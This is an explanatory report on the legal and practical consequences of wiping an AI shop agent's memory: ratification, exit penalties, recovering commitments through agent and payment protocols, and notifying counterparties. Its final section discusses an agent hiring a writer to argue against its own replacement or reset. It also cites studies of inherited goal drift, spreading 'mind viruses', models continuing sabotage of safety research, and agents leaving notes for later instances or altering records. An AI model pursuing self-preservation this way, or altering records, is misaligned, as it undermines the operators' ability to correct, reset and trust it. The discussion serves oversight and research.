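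Ratification is hard to apply to a deal made by an AI agent, because an AI agent is not an agent in the legal sense. In the case the American Law Institute describes, a court refused to let companies ratify an unlawful text message because the sender was not their agent and had not claimed to be. If a court instead treats the AI agent as the shop's tool, its acts are already the shop's, so there is nothing to ratify. Ratification therefore matters mainly where a court declines to attribute the deal to the shop but thinks the owner's later conduct should count.

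Under the usual rule, an owner can't ratify a deal without knowing about it. The Ninth Circuit's *Ratification*, a model jury instruction used in federal courts in the western United States, requires a conscious decision to approve the act, made with "full and complete knowledge of all relevant events". Page writes in *Necessity Of Full Knowledge Of Facts*, part of an old American treatise, that an owner who keeps money that could only have come from an unauthorized sale ratifies the sale. Delivering goods under a contract, however, ratifies it only if the owner knew of the contract. In *What Amounts To Ratification*, a company that pays an employee's wages does not ratify a promise to pay the employee's rent as well if it never knew about that promise.

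By this reasoning, an owner who accepts the June coffee and pays the invoice ratifies what the invoice shows, 20 kg at $15 a kilogram, but doesn't clearly ratify a standing order with no end date. If the owner later learns that there was more to the deal, some laws let them rescind the ratification. The Guam Code Annotated (*18 GCA § 20211*), for example, allows this when someone ratified with imperfect knowledge of the material facts.

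The *Restatement* protects people who ratify without knowing the facts only if they didn't realize that facts were missing. That could hurt an operator who has just wiped an agent, because the shop's owner knows that the agent's records are gone. If the owner keeps taking the coffee for months without asking the roaster what terms the agent agreed to, a court could reasonably find that the owner accepted the risk of those terms, whatever they were.

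Even without ratification, a business that knowingly keeps goods it could have returned generally has to pay what they are worth. The owner can therefore decide whether to accept future deliveries, but has to pay for coffee the shop has already served.

### Putting a price on leaving

*Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach* (Sandholm and Lesser, 2001) proposes that contracts between negotiating programs should set a decommitment penalty for each side, so that either can leave at any time by paying its penalty to the other.

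The usual alternative is a contract whose duties depend on listed future events. Nobody can list every event that might matter, and if only one side can observe an event, that side may lie about it. The earlier coffee order that lapses at each reset has this defect. If the shop instead pays a penalty to leave, the roaster doesn't need to know why it is leaving.

Take a single delivery of coffee. Let *c* be the contract price, *x* the price elsewhere and *p* the shop's penalty. A shop that ignores what the roaster might do should leave when

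x + p < c

If the contract price is $300, a rival charges $220 and the penalty for leaving is $50, the shop pays $270 in total to switch. It saves $30, and the roaster receives the $50 penalty.

But the roaster might want to leave too. If it goes first, the shop is free, pays no penalty and collects the roaster's penalty, *r*. Suppose the shop has to decide first and thinks the roaster will leave with probability *q*. Staying then costs, on average,

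(1 − q)c + q(x − r)

With a one-in-four chance and a $50 penalty for the roaster, staying costs the shop $267.50 on average. Leaving costs $270, so the shop stays. Three times out of four it then pays $300 for coffee when it could have left for $270. Sandholm and Lesser warn that such reluctance to leave can keep a contract in force when both sides would be better off without it.

Both sides can expect to do better under a contract that either can leave by paying a penalty than under any fully binding contract, if there is some chance that the buyer will find a price below what the seller expects to get elsewhere, or that the seller will find one above what the buyer expects to pay. The penalties can also make deals possible that neither side would accept if it could never leave. The proof assumes that both sides care only about their average payoff, and in any particular case the penalty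 may not cover what the abandoned side loses.

The shop's agent did not agree to an exit fee, so the model gives the owner no right to cancel the current coffee order by setting a fee now. The model does support including one in the next order, before either side knows who will want to use it.

The U.S. Code's *Title 11—Bankruptcy § 365* lets the trustee managing a bankrupt business, with a court's approval, assume (keep) or reject any "executory" contract, meaning one that neither side has finished performing. To assume a contract on which the business has defaulted, the trustee generally has to fix the default and compensate the other side for its losses, or give adequate assurance that both will happen promptly. The trustee must also give adequate assurance of future performance. In a liquidation, most contracts count as rejected if the trustee does nothing for 60 days.

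Rejection is a breach, so the other side can claim damages. But the claim ranks with those of unsecured creditors, who may receive only cents on the dollar, as the U.S. Supreme Court explained in *Mission Product Holdings, Inc. v. Tempnology, LLC* (2019). The Court held by eight votes to one that rejection cannot rescind rights the contract has already granted, according to SCOTUSblog's *Mission Product Holdings Inc. v. Tempnology, LLC*. A company that had licensed its trademark therefore couldn't take the license back by rejecting the agreement.

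After a reset, an owner is in something like the position of a bankruptcy trustee, responsible for half-performed contracts that someone else made. The shop would do well to follow the trustee's routine of deciding on each contract by a set date, making up any missed payments before demanding more deliveries, and treating refusal to perform as a breach. But it shouldn't get the discount on damages that bankruptcy allows. Creditors of a bankrupt business accept partial payment because there isn't enough money to pay them all, and a court supervises the process. A solvent shop that has lost its records can still pay in full. If a reset brought the same discount, owners would have a reason to wipe their agents whenever their deals went bad.

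### The coffee, the discount, the cups and the Saturdays

The coffee order is the easiest commitment for the owner to end lawfully. It has no end date, so in most places the shop can end it by giving reasonable notice. If one month is reasonable, the shop pays $300 for one more delivery of 20 kg. If three months is reasonable, it pays $900 for three deliveries. These figures change if the agent accepted a minimum term or a longer notice period, which the owner may learn only from the roaster's copy. A court might also expect more notice if the roaster had bought beans or equipment especially for the shop, and in France a long relationship would have the same effect. An owner who just wants less coffee can ask the roaster to agree to 10 kg a month for $150.

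Whether the shop can retract the discount depends mostly on timing. The promise takes effect when the customer orders, so until then it is probably an offer, which an American or English shop can usually withdraw without owing anything. The shop should withdraw it quickly and clearly, because the customer can accept at any moment. In the United States, a signed promise to hold the price until a certain date could prevent withdrawal, and in Germany the offer might bind the shop for a while even without such a promise. If the customer let a rival's 30% discount lapse because of the agent's promise, they have lost $1,200, and an American court might award them that amount even though there was never a contract. English courts are much more reluctant to base a new claim on reliance alone.

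Once the customer has accepted, and if no defense of mistake applies, honoring the discount usually costs the shop less than refusing. Honoring it loses the shop $1,600, while refusing could cost $3,200 in damages if the customer has to pay $4,000 for the same goods elsewhere. The losses are equal only if stock is so limited that refusing lets the shop make a full-price sale it couldn't otherwise make, for a profit of $1,600. Renegotiating may be better than either. At 40% off, the customer would pay $2,400, which is what the goods cost the shop. The customer has no duty to accept, but one who doubted the 80% discount from the start might be glad to.

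An owner who has the right to withdraw an offer may still owe the customer something. On Scanlon's view, a customer who asked an honest question and received a firm answer has a claim even before ordering. The owner could reasonably meet it with an apology and a smaller discount. A customer who spent an hour pushing the discount up has much less to complain about.

The shop may have nothing to retract in the case of the cups. Its agent agreed on a price for six months but not on a quantity, so the shop can buy cheaper cups elsewhere unless the agent also promised a minimum order or promised to buy only from this supplier. The supplier is more likely to want to withdraw. If the shop buys 1,000 cups a month, it pays $1,200 over the six months at 20 cents each but only $120 at the mistaken price of 2 cents, leaving the supplier $1,080 short. If the shop knew about the mistake, it probably couldn't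 hold the supplier to that price. Even at an ordinary price, the supplier may not have to keep its offer open for the full six months if the shop gave nothing in return for the promise. American sales law would protect a signed promise for only three months, and English law generally wouldn't protect it at all.

Law and morality are furthest apart on the Saturday shifts. Most years have 13 Saturdays from 1 June to the end of August, so if a shift pays $160, the worker is counting on $2,080. In most of the United States, an employer can change future hours without the worker's consent unless a contract or union agreement prevents it. Oregon requires large retailers to give two weeks' notice of schedules and pay extra for late changes, but the law doesn't cover a small shop. In England, a firm promise of particular days can become part of the employment contract, and the shop would then need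 the worker's agreement to change it. Damages would be lower if the worker found other work on those days.

If the shop needs someone on Saturdays anyway, it loses little by honoring the shifts. If it doesn't, the owner should find out what the worker gave up to be free, such as another job or a summer course. A worker who turned down a weekend job in May has a strong moral claim to the shifts, or at least to enough notice and pay to look for another job, even where an American court would award nothing.

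## Finding the commitments and telling the counterparties

The owner can't decide what to do about the worker's Saturdays until learning that the agent promised them. The wipe removed the agent's notes, so the owner has to rebuild the list of commitments from records that other systems and people still hold.

### Rebuilding the list

An owner who plans a reset should export the agent's records first. The export shortens the search for commitments but doesn't replace it, because the agent may have recorded a promise wrongly or not at all.

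1. Stop the agent from making new deals. Copy its memory, scheduled jobs, task list and conversation transcripts to a place the reset won't touch. If the wipe has already happened, check whether the product still holds transcripts or old versions of the memory.
2. Search the emails, chats and texts the agent sent for phrases such as "I'll", "once", "every month" and "until". Then read the replies, in which the other side may have accepted, changed or given up what the agent promised.
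3. Look through orders, invoices, and bank and card statements for anything unfinished or repeated.
4. Check calendars, the rota, the ticket system and the scheduler for entries dated after the reset.
5. Collect signed payment authorizations, and ask other firms' agents which tasks they have open with the shop.
6. Match each item to a counterparty. Write down what the shop owes, on what condition, until when, and whether anyone has released it. Mark any term that is still unknown.

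The search should go back to the agent's first day, because a twelve-month retainer may have been agreed in a single early message. A fresh agent can do much of the reading, but it should have read-only access so that it can't repeat an old order. A person should check any commitment the agent reports as released, because in work by Wei and colleagues, models that kept their own ledgers often recorded releases from people who had no right to grant them. The search should also cover notes that survived the reset, since their contents can be forgotten too, as Andon Market's attendance policy was.

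How easy a promise is to find depends partly on how the agent made it. An anchored promise, as Tang and colleagues use the term, should have left a job, a ticket or a note, though perhaps one too brief to identify the counterparty. Promises without any of these are the hardest to find, because they exist only in the messages that made them, and they are also the most likely to fail.

| Commitment | Where the owner could find it | What may be missing there | If the shop's only record was the agent's memory |
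|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Coffee order | The roaster's invoices and the agent's order email | The notice period | The next delivery reveals it |
| (b) Discount | The chat service's log | Whether the customer has acted on it | The owner learns of it when the customer orders |
| (c) Cup price | Messages or tasks exchanged with the supplier's agent | Any minimum quantity | The owner may overpay and never notice |
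| (d) Mug email | The chat service's log | The customer's email address | The owner misses it unless the customer complains |
| (e) Saturday shifts | Texts to the worker, and the rota | Later weeks, if the rota stops in June | The worker turns up, or objects to a new rota |
| (f) Retainer | Emails to the freelancer and two bank payments | The 12-month term, on the bank statement | The payments look like two finished jobs |

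If the chat service keeps no log, searching the shop's own systems won't find the mug promise. The owner could add a line to the mugs' product page asking customers to get in touch if the shop promised to email them. The customer might see it even though the shop doesn't know who they are.

### What agent and payment protocols record

When agents deal with each other through a shared protocol, the counterparty may hold a usable record. A2A (Agent2Agent) is an open standard that lets one agent delegate work to another. It records each piece of work as a task with an identifier and a state, such as "working" or "completed". The agent that requested the work can later list its tasks, most recently updated first. After a memory reset, the shop's agent could therefore ask the supplier's agent about a cup negotiation it no longer remembers. It would need the shop's login, because the list includes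 only tasks the authenticated client is allowed to see.

The task list can also be incomplete. Ghumare explains in *A2A v1.0* (2026) that an agent may answer a simple request with a plain message and create no task. If the supplier's agent confirmed the six-month price that way, the list would not include that commitment. Ghumare also tells developers that software receiving task updates must check that it created the task. After a wipe, the shop's agent might have no record of the task and could throw away a genuine update.

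Identifiers don't always match across firms either. In MuleSoft's agent software, a broker that passes work between agents assigns new task and context identifiers at each step and stores the mapping internally, so the number in the shop's export may not appear in the supplier's records. But the broker can also load earlier conversation history when a caller it recognizes reuses an old context identifier. An owner who exports nothing else should at least save the context identifiers, because one of them might recover the history of a whole negotiation.

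Purchases can leave stronger evidence. *Agentic Payment Protocol*, the specification for Google's AP2 payment standard, provides for two signed authorizations called mandates. A checkout mandate proves to the merchant that the agent may buy a particular basket of goods, and a payment mandate proves to the payment firms that the agent may pay for it. The merchant signs the basket, and both mandates contain a cryptographic fingerprint of it, so nobody can later attach the payment to different goods. Signed receipts record whether each mandate was accepted.

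If a person is present, they approve the exact basket. Otherwise they sign an "open" mandate that sets limits, and the agent signs the final purchase with its own key. The merchant can hold a copy of the checkout records, and the payment firms can hold copies of the payment records, so wiping the shop's agent removes only one copy of each.

The AP2 specification does not cover three things an owner would care about after a reset: how long anyone must keep these records, how to retrieve them, and how one agent delegates a mandate to another. The protocol's designers write that an automatic way to fetch a checkout mandate by the payment's transaction number would be very useful, but the current version has none. The owner would have to find the transaction on the bank statement and ask the merchant about it.

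After a reset, an agent may not know that it has already used an open mandate that hasn't expired. AP2 forbids an agent to present another open mandate unless it has received a rejection of the previous one, which prevents one permission from paying for several purchases. The protocol recommends the shortest workable expiry date, and the owner should list any unexpired mandates before letting the agent buy again.

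A signed authorization also needs a link to the task it was for. Luitel (2026), in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, imagines an agent that buys a shirt when its user told it only to find one for under $30. The retailer has a valid order, the payment service has a charge, and the agent's provider has the instruction, but nothing connects the three records. Luitel proposes a task reference, a random identifier that is sent with each request and appears in every company's records. The reference doesn't authorize anything by itself, so the provider would also sign a record tying it to the user's approved limits.

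Luitel wants task references to be short-lived and visible only to the companies involved, to protect privacy. But an owner reconstructing a year of dealings would want every party to keep the reference until the last payment. One solution is for the reference to stop working as a credential but stay in each company's records for as long as the commitment lasts.

### The Legal Context Protocol

Payment records show what someone paid but often not what the parties agreed. The Legal Context Protocol, launched in June 2026, is meant to fill that gap. The American Arbitration Association and the technology company Integra Ledger maintain it as an open standard, according to the association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol*.

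Before committing to a deal, an agent downloads the terms and computes their fingerprint, a short string that would change if anyone altered the text. It compares this with the fingerprint quoted for the deal. If they match and the agent goes ahead, the software records the fingerprint with the payment, and each side keeps a copy of the terms. Either side can later recompute the fingerprint from its copy and check it against the payment record.

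After a reset, the fingerprint in the payment record would help the shop as long as one copy of the terms survived. The roaster could send its copy, and the owner could check it against the fingerprint without trusting the roaster. But a fingerprint can't be turned back into the text, so if both sides lost their copies, the payment record would prove only that some terms had existed.

Legal Context Protocol's *Appendix E*, from a draft published before the launch, describes four levels of proof.

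| Level | What it adds | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Terms at a fixed place on the seller's website | Whether the seller has changed them since |
| 2 | A fingerprint of the terms | Whether the buyer expressly agreed |
| 3 | The buyer's signature on that fingerprint, with the time | Whether the agent had authority to sign |
| 4 | A way to resolve disputes, the governing law and a contact | Whether a court would enforce the terms |

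In that draft, Legal Context Protocol's *The Standard* requires only a link to the terms, so a seller can comply without any fingerprint. Whichever side kept better records then has the advantage in a dispute. The draft predicts that this will be the larger party, but if one side has reset its agent's memory, it may be the other side.

Negotiated terms are harder to recover than published ones. The Legal Context Protocol describes private terms in Integra's implementation as "intentionally not persistent", so the cup price might exist only in the two agents' own records. The protocol attaches terms to payments, so it would not help the owner find promises that involve no payment, such as emailing a customer or giving a worker Saturday shifts. The American Arbitration Association acknowledges that the protocol doesn't make an agreement enforceable.

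### Working out who the counterparty is

The name on a message doesn't always identify the person the shop owes something to. The discount customer might have chatted under a first name, paid for earlier orders from a business account and then emailed from a personal address. Treating these as three people could lead the owner to honor one promise twice, or to find a promise but miss its later release. Treating two people as one could reveal one customer's dealings to the other. An order number or delivery address can suggest a match, but the safest confirmation is a reply from the account that received the promise.

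If the counterparty used an agent, the claim still belongs to the counterparty. The cup supplier's agent is only the channel through which the shop reached the firm. A2A agents publish an "agent card", a file that describes the agent and can name the organization providing it. But that organization may be a software company rather than the cup supplier. Luitel points out that a retailer may recognize the provider without knowing which agent it dealt with. The owner should confirm the supplier's identity from an invoice or a delivery, and then find a person there.

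Sometimes an agent doesn't reveal that it is acting for anyone. Suppose a buying agent reserved 200 mugs in May and gave only a delivery address. If the agent were human, American law would usually treat both the agent and the undisclosed principal as parties to the contract. Software can't be a party, so the principal is the only one on the buying side. The owner should write to the account that made the reservation and ask who it was acting for. Until someone who controls that account answers, the owner shouldn't disclose the terms to a stranger who claims to be the buyer.

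A reset also makes it easier to claim falsely that the agent promised something, because the reset agent can't contradict the claim. Announcing publicly that the shop has lost its records would invite more false claims. The owner should ask for the date, the account used and a full copy of the exchange, and compare these with the chat provider's log or the email server. A screenshot is useful evidence but easy to alter.

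The more a promise would cost to honor, the more proof the owner should require. If someone says the agent promised them an email about mugs, the owner might as well send it, but a claim to 80% off a $4,000 order deserves a careful check. A missing record is poor evidence that the claimant is lying if the owner deleted the memory that would have held it. If outside records are missing too, the owner has to weigh how specific the account is, whether it fits other dealings at the time, and whether the claimant acted as if the promise were real.

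### What the owner is taken to know

One legal reason for an owner to search for an agent's commitments, rather than wait for claims to arrive, is imputation, the rule that charges a principal with facts its agent knew. *When Is a Principal Charged with an Agent's Knowledge?* (DeMott, 2003) illustrates the rule with Isabella, an art collector who hires Bernard to buy land for a museum. Bernard learns that Maisie has an unrecorded claim on the land, keeps quiet and completes the purchase. If the law imputes Bernard's knowledge to Isabella, Maisie can enforce her claim as if Isabella had known about it.

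Courts have traditionally given two reasons for treating a principal as knowing what its agent knows. One is that principal and agent count as a single person, but then the agent should also be taken to know whatever the principal knows, and generally isn't. The other is that agents have a duty to pass on important facts, so courts may assume they did. Yet the rule applies even when the principal told the agent to say nothing or can prove that the agent said nothing.

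DeMott's explanation of imputation starts from the principal's control. Isabella chooses Bernard, instructs him and decides how to pay him, so she influences what he reports. If his silence protected her, she could keep the deals that turned out well and disown the rest. Imputation also gives her a reason to set up a good system for reporting bad news.

However, a principal isn't normally treated as knowing facts that an agent had to keep confidential for someone else, or facts known to an agent who has turned against the principal, for example because Henry, the seller, bribed Bernard to hide Maisie's claim. Even then, American courts treat the principal as knowing what the agent knew if the principal keeps the benefit of the deal after learning what the agent did.

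Imputation could matter in the shop's cup deal. Suppose the old agent recognized that the supplier's 2-cent price was a mistake. If the law treats the owner as having recognized it too, the shop may not be able to hold the supplier to that price, even though the owner first saw it in June.

Human agents also forget things, and DeMott's discussion of this seems at first to favor the owner. The law doesn't charge a principal with knowing something the agent had forgotten by the time the agent acted for that principal. In an old New York case, a lawyer who had handled a mortgage for one client later bought the same property for a university. The court thought the lawyer had probably forgotten the mortgage among many similar ones, so it didn't charge the university with knowing about it.

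But the cases DeMott discusses mainly concern facts that agents learned before they began working for the principal, when they had no duty to remember them for the principal. The shop's agent learned about its deals while working for the shop. DeMott also prefers that courts presume an agent still remembers recent facts, because forgetting "bad facts" can be convenient. A deliberate wipe is more like an instruction to keep quiet than a lapse of memory, so it probably wouldn't protect the owner. This is an inference, because the cases involve human agents, not resets.

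In American law, a formal notice given to an agent with authority to receive it takes effect against the principal, even if the agent doesn't pass it on. If the discount customer accepted the offer in a message to the shop's agent on 29 May, the owner can't safely assume on 3 June that the shop can still withdraw it. Searching the replies first would reveal the acceptance.

Much of this may not apply to software, since DeMott doesn't regard an AI agent as a legal agent. Unlike Bernard, software doesn't fear losing a commission. It is also unclear whether an agent "knows" a fact in a file it never loads. A court could avoid these problems by treating the agent's files and inbox as the shop's own records, which would leave the owner in much the same position.

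In another of DeMott's examples, Isabella knows that a painting is a forgery and lets an unsuspecting Bernard sell it as genuine. She is using him to mislead the buyer, which DeMott compares to handing the buyer a catalog that Isabella knows is wrong. An owner who remembers the 80% discount, wipes the agent and lets the fresh one tell the customer that no such offer existed would be doing the same thing, regardless of what the software knows.

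### Authority that lasts until the other side hears otherwise

A second reason to contact counterparties is that they may keep trusting the agent after the owner has stopped. A reset doesn't by itself remove the agent's authority, and the shop's agent kept its tools. But an owner who has just discovered an unapproved discount may well put new limits on that authority at the time of the reset.

Suppose that on 1 June the owner also forbids the agent to increase any order without approval. The roaster has filled the agent's coffee orders for months and doesn't know about the new rule. A week later the fresh agent orders 40 kg instead of 20, at a cost of $600. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, withdrawing actual authority doesn't by itself end apparent authority, which lasts until the other side can no longer reasonably believe that the agent has permission. The roaster could probably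 hold the shop to the larger order.

If a court treats the agent as the shop's tool, the roaster can make the simpler argument that the order came from the shop's usual address. Either way, a message to the roaster protects the owner much more than a private change to the agent's instructions. It doesn't undo earlier orders, though, because it limits only what the roaster can reasonably believe from then on.

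Besides switching off a retired agent, the owner should remove its chat window, tell regular suppliers who now does the buying, and have a person read its old inbox, where acceptances and cancellations may still arrive. The owner should also revoke the agent's access to accounts. Luitel notes that a permission approved weeks earlier may still produce a valid token for checking out today, so a retailer's system could keep accepting purchases the owner no longer wants.

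### What to say, to whom and when

A notice should let the counterparty see what the shop believes it owes and correct any mistake. The owner might write this to the roaster:

> We have lost our purchasing assistant's records from before 1 June. Your May invoice shows that we buy 20 kg of coffee a month at $15 a kg, and we will pay for the June delivery as usual. Please send me your copy of the order, including any end date or notice period. From today, I have to approve any larger order. You can reach me on the number on our earlier orders.

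The message tells the roaster what will happen next and names a person to call. If the owner has grounds for withdrawing, the message should state the withdrawal outright and give its date.

An unexpected email about lost records can look like fraud. Sending it from the shop's usual address and mentioning an invoice number will help. The owner should state the terms that the records support and ask for a copy of anything else. A bare question such as "What did we promise you?" would make it easy for someone to inflate a claim.

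The right time to write depends on what the counterparty is about to do.

| Counterparty | When to write | What to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Roaster | Before the next delivery | Missing terms and the agent's new limits |
| Discount customer | Immediately, before the customer orders | Whether the shop will honor, change or withdraw the offer |
| Cup supplier | Before buying more cups | The price, its end date and any minimum quantity |
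| Mug customer | At once if the shop can't send the promised email | Whether the customer still wants it |
| Worker | Before the next rota is final | Which Saturdays the worker is counting on |
| Freelancer | Before the next payment | The agreed term, the work and any release |

The owner should contact a person at the cup supplier as well as its agent. Under A2A, adding a message to a finished task produces an error, so news about a completed negotiation has to go in a new message. Asking the supplier's agent to cancel an unfinished task isn't enough, because the protocol doesn't guarantee that cancellation will succeed.

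The owner doesn't need to tell a counterparty about the reset if the owner knows the full terms, will perform on time, hasn't changed what the agent may do with that counterparty, and doesn't need the counterparty to do anything differently. For example, once the owner has found the mug promise and scheduled the email, the customer needs only that email. An earlier message about lost records would worry the customer for no benefit.

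Silence is much riskier when the shop's part will be late or a term is missing. The worker may turn down other jobs while the owner waits to see whether anyone mentions Saturdays. The shop can also send a short individual message to each person whose conversation with the agent was lost, asking whether they are waiting for anything without suggesting that it owes them something.

### Keeping records without keeping everything

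Saving every conversation forever would be the safest way to prepare for all this, but those conversations contain personal data. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires businesses to keep such data no longer than their purposes need and gives people a right to have it erased in some circumstances. The right has exceptions, including for data that a business needs to comply with a legal duty or to bring or defend a legal claim. But needing the records of one disputed promise doesn't justify keeping all of the agent's chats.

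Deleting too much carries its own legal risk. If a party should have expected a lawsuit and loses electronic evidence because it didn't take reasonable steps to preserve it, American federal courts can act against that party. If the discount customer has already threatened to sue, the owner should save that conversation before resetting the agent, even if the shop normally deletes chats after a month.

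A proposed American law wouldn't settle the conflict. The AI AGENT Act, which Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026, would mainly let consumers authorize agents to act for them on online platforms, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). A June draft from Warner's office (2026) would require such agents to keep real-time records of their actions and give them to the user, unless the user had told the agent to delete them. The duty would protect the user, who in a case like the shop's is on the agent's side. The roaster would get no right to see the records or stop their deletion.

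One way to reduce the conflict is to keep proof of an action without its contents. IETF's *Acta Signed Receipts* (2026), a draft specification, describes signed receipts that record which tool an agent used, what the system decided about it and when, but not the prompt or the data sent. Such a receipt could help show that someone had altered a log. It would not be enough to rebuild the shop's list, because "email tool, allowed, 14 May" doesn't identify the recipient or the promise.

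A commitment ledger sits between the two. For the mug customer, the shop needs an email address, the name of the mug, the promise and its status, and a copy of the message containing the promise. It doesn't need the rest of the chat, in which the customer may have mentioned an illness or a home address. The owner should keep the entry until the shop has kept its promise or the customer has released it, and afterwards only as long as a dispute is realistically possible. That could be years for a large contract, since the usual time limit for contract claims in England is six years, but a few weeks is probably enough for an email about mugs.

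A customer may ask the shop to delete their data while a promise to them is still open. If the owner erases the mug customer's email address, nobody can send the promised email. The customer can release the shop from the promise, but a deletion request doesn't clearly do that, and they may have forgotten that the email depends on the address. The owner should explain this and ask whether to keep the address for the email or delete it, and should delete the rest of the conversation without waiting for the answer.

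## How commitments could carry a reset agent's aims forward

Suppose a shop owner reset an agent partly because it had begun promoting itself to customers. Before the reset, the agent had put a freelancer on retainer to argue that the shop should keep it in charge. The reset may have removed the agent's aim of promoting itself, but the contract that serves that aim would continue. The ledger entry for the retainer would give the sum, the dates and an address, but it probably wouldn't explain why the agent hired someone to make that argument.

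Step by step, the argument is this:

1. An operator sometimes resets an agent partly to remove an aim it has drifted into.
2. The agent made some of its commitments because they served that aim.
3. After the wipe, other people will perform those commitments or ask the shop to perform its side.
4. The aim therefore keeps having effects, or reaches the fresh agent again.

An aim here is a result that an agent's choices keep favoring, so the argument doesn't depend on software wanting anything. The argument's safest premise is that other people will keep their side of an agreement after the agent's memory is reset. A coffee roaster, for example, will deliver an order whether or not the agent remembers placing it. The premise that agents make commitments to further aims their operators would reject is much less certain.

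### Three routes past the wipe

The simplest route doesn't involve the fresh agent at all. If the old agent set up a monthly payment, the bank sends $200, the freelancer writes a post, and customers read that the shop is lucky to have its agent. If nobody notices, the shop pays for ten more months, or $2,000. If the owner finds the contract at once and can end it on one month's notice, the shop pays $200. An owner who finds it after *k* more payments pays, in dollars,

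200 × min(k + 1, 10)

so overlooking it for three payments brings the cost to $800. These sums measure only what the shop spends. The posts might persuade many people or none.

A counterparty can also give the old task back to the reset agent. Suppose the freelancer writes in June, "Here's the post on why the shop should stick with its agent, as we agreed. What should July's cover?" A helpful agent will suggest a topic. It may also make a note that it manages a series of posts about its own merits, and so take up the old project again. The freelancer has done nothing wrong by asking. Even someone outside the deal might revive the project, since nearly all the models that Wei and colleagues tested obeyed a bystander who reinstated a cancelled request.

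The fresh agent can learn from such a message what the shop owes, but the message can't oblige it to share the old agent's purpose, because one agent cannot directly commit another, as Tang and colleagues note.

The third route is the cost of withdrawing. If the contract has no notice clause and the freelancer could claim the full $2,000, ending it saves nothing, and the owner may decide to take the posts because the shop is paying for them anyway. That would be a mistake, because the shop could keep paying but ask for posts about coffee instead, and the freelancer would probably agree for the same $200.

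### Business, drift or a plan

At least three histories could lie behind the retainer.

It may be ordinary business. The owner asked for someone to write posts for the shop's website, and the freelancer suggested a few about running a shop with AI because they attract readers.

An agent's long-term commitment may come from unnoticed drift in its goals. Suppose customers complained about the chat window in March, and the owner told the agent to get it some good press that week. If the agent saved this as a lasting priority, a twelve-month retainer would be a sensible way to pursue it. *The Memory Trap* (2026) gives good reason to take this seriously. In its experiments, a user told an agent to prioritize speed on one task, and the agent then wrote a note for later sessions. Depending on the model, 77% to 99% of these notes recorded the request as a standing goal. Only 32 of 575 tied it to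 the original task. The notes also made agents more likely to skip safety checks later.

Or the agent may have planned it. It might have found signs that the owner was considering a reset, then hired a writer to argue against one.

In all three cases, an outside observer would see the same emailed offer, monthly payment and post praising the agent. An agent that planned to outlast a reset would want long terms, automatic payments and a counterparty who expects the money. Ordinary businesses also want these because they save work.

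Resets also leave observers with a biased sample of an agent's arrangements. Suppose an agent makes a hundred arrangements for routine reasons, and ten of them happen to run without it. After the reset, only those ten are still running, and as a group they look designed to last. *Persona Parasitology*, a discussion of AI characters that spread among users, makes the related point that a persona's intent can differ from the pattern's fitness. A pattern can persist because its traits help it persist, even if nobody intended it to.

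The best evidence for telling these histories apart is in the agent's records from before the deal. The owner would look for a request to commission the posts, a mention of the coming reset, or a sales summary that left out the retainer. A wipe destroys much of these records unless the owner exports them first. Even with the notes in hand, the owner may not be able to tell how much harm they did. *The Memory Trap* found that the breadth of a note's wording did not consistently predict unsafe behavior.

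### Experiments on inherited goals

No published experiment appears to have tested whether commitments carry an agent's aims past a reset. The nearest work concerns investments.

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had language models manage a simulated fund. The models' lasting goal was to minimize carbon emissions, but they had to maximize profit first, as a temporary step. By the end of the temporary phase more than 95% of each portfolio was in stocks chosen for profit. The models then had to notice that the phase was over, buy low-emission stocks and sell the old ones. The researchers scored failure to sell as

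drift through inaction = ψₑ − ψ_b

where ψₑ is the share of the final portfolio still in the old type of stock, and ψ_b is the share in a comparison run that never had the temporary goal. Negative results count as zero.

Models drifted more by failing to sell than by buying the wrong stocks. Claude 3.5 Haiku bought almost none of the wrong stocks, but it kept more of its old stock the longer the temporary phase had lasted.

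In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) added a change of model partway through and swapped the goals, making low emissions the temporary aim and profit the lasting one. An older, weaker model, GPT-4o-mini, ran the fund for the 32 steps of the temporary phase and ten more. Newer models then took over, given its whole history. Most identified profit as the current goal and invested new money accordingly, but they didn't sell the low-emission stocks they had inherited. Only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero drift within ten steps.

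A retainer is a little like one of those stocks, because an earlier agent took it on for an earlier goal and it stays in place until somebody acts. But the successors in the experiment could read the old history, and Arike and colleagues found signs that models drift mainly by repeating patterns in what they have read. A memory wipe removes those patterns along with the agent's record of its commitments, so a fresh agent could have the right aim and not know there was anything to cancel.

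Menon and colleagues tested whether new instructions could replace a wipe. They reversed a model's goal in its instructions but left its history in place. The standard versions of Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch to the new goal, although Sonnet usually switched when it could reason first. GPT and Gemini models switched at once. All of these models are now well behind the most capable ones, so the results are better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does today.

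In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied "mind viruses", ideas or goals that lead the agents adopting them to pass them on. In one setup, two agents exchanged messages in a short session, after which each lost its conversation but kept its files. An agent that had picked up the goal then met a new agent, and so on for up to ten meetings. Some goals stayed mostly intact. Others kept spreading but changed along the way. For example, a call for AI rights became a practice of treating the next agent as real.

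The researchers deliberately developed these goals by repeatedly rewriting them and keeping the versions that spread best. Frontier models tended to resist them, and a brief warning in an agent's instructions stopped nearly all of them. The experiment shows that outside files and other agents can return a goal to an agent whose conversation is gone, but it involved no contracts. A contract might preserve an aim more faithfully than a chain of agents, because the freelancer has the original wording and is paid to follow it, but this is a guess by analogy.

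A fresh agent that receives a half-finished project could also stop and question it. In *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, the British government's AI Security Institute gave models a task history in which another model had begun to sabotage research. Claude Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 in none. None of the four began sabotage unprompted. Those rates are low, but the histories showed an intent to sabotage, and a request for next month's blog post would give a fresh agent much less reason for suspicion.

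The software developer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4 generally continued certain projects it believed a past instance of itself had started. Anthropic attributed this to too much deference to whoever seemed to be giving the instructions. An "as we agreed" message might work through the same deference. *Notes on Claude 4 System Card* and Anthropic report that models in simulated tests have sometimes left notes for later instances or altered records, though the notes would probably have achieved little.

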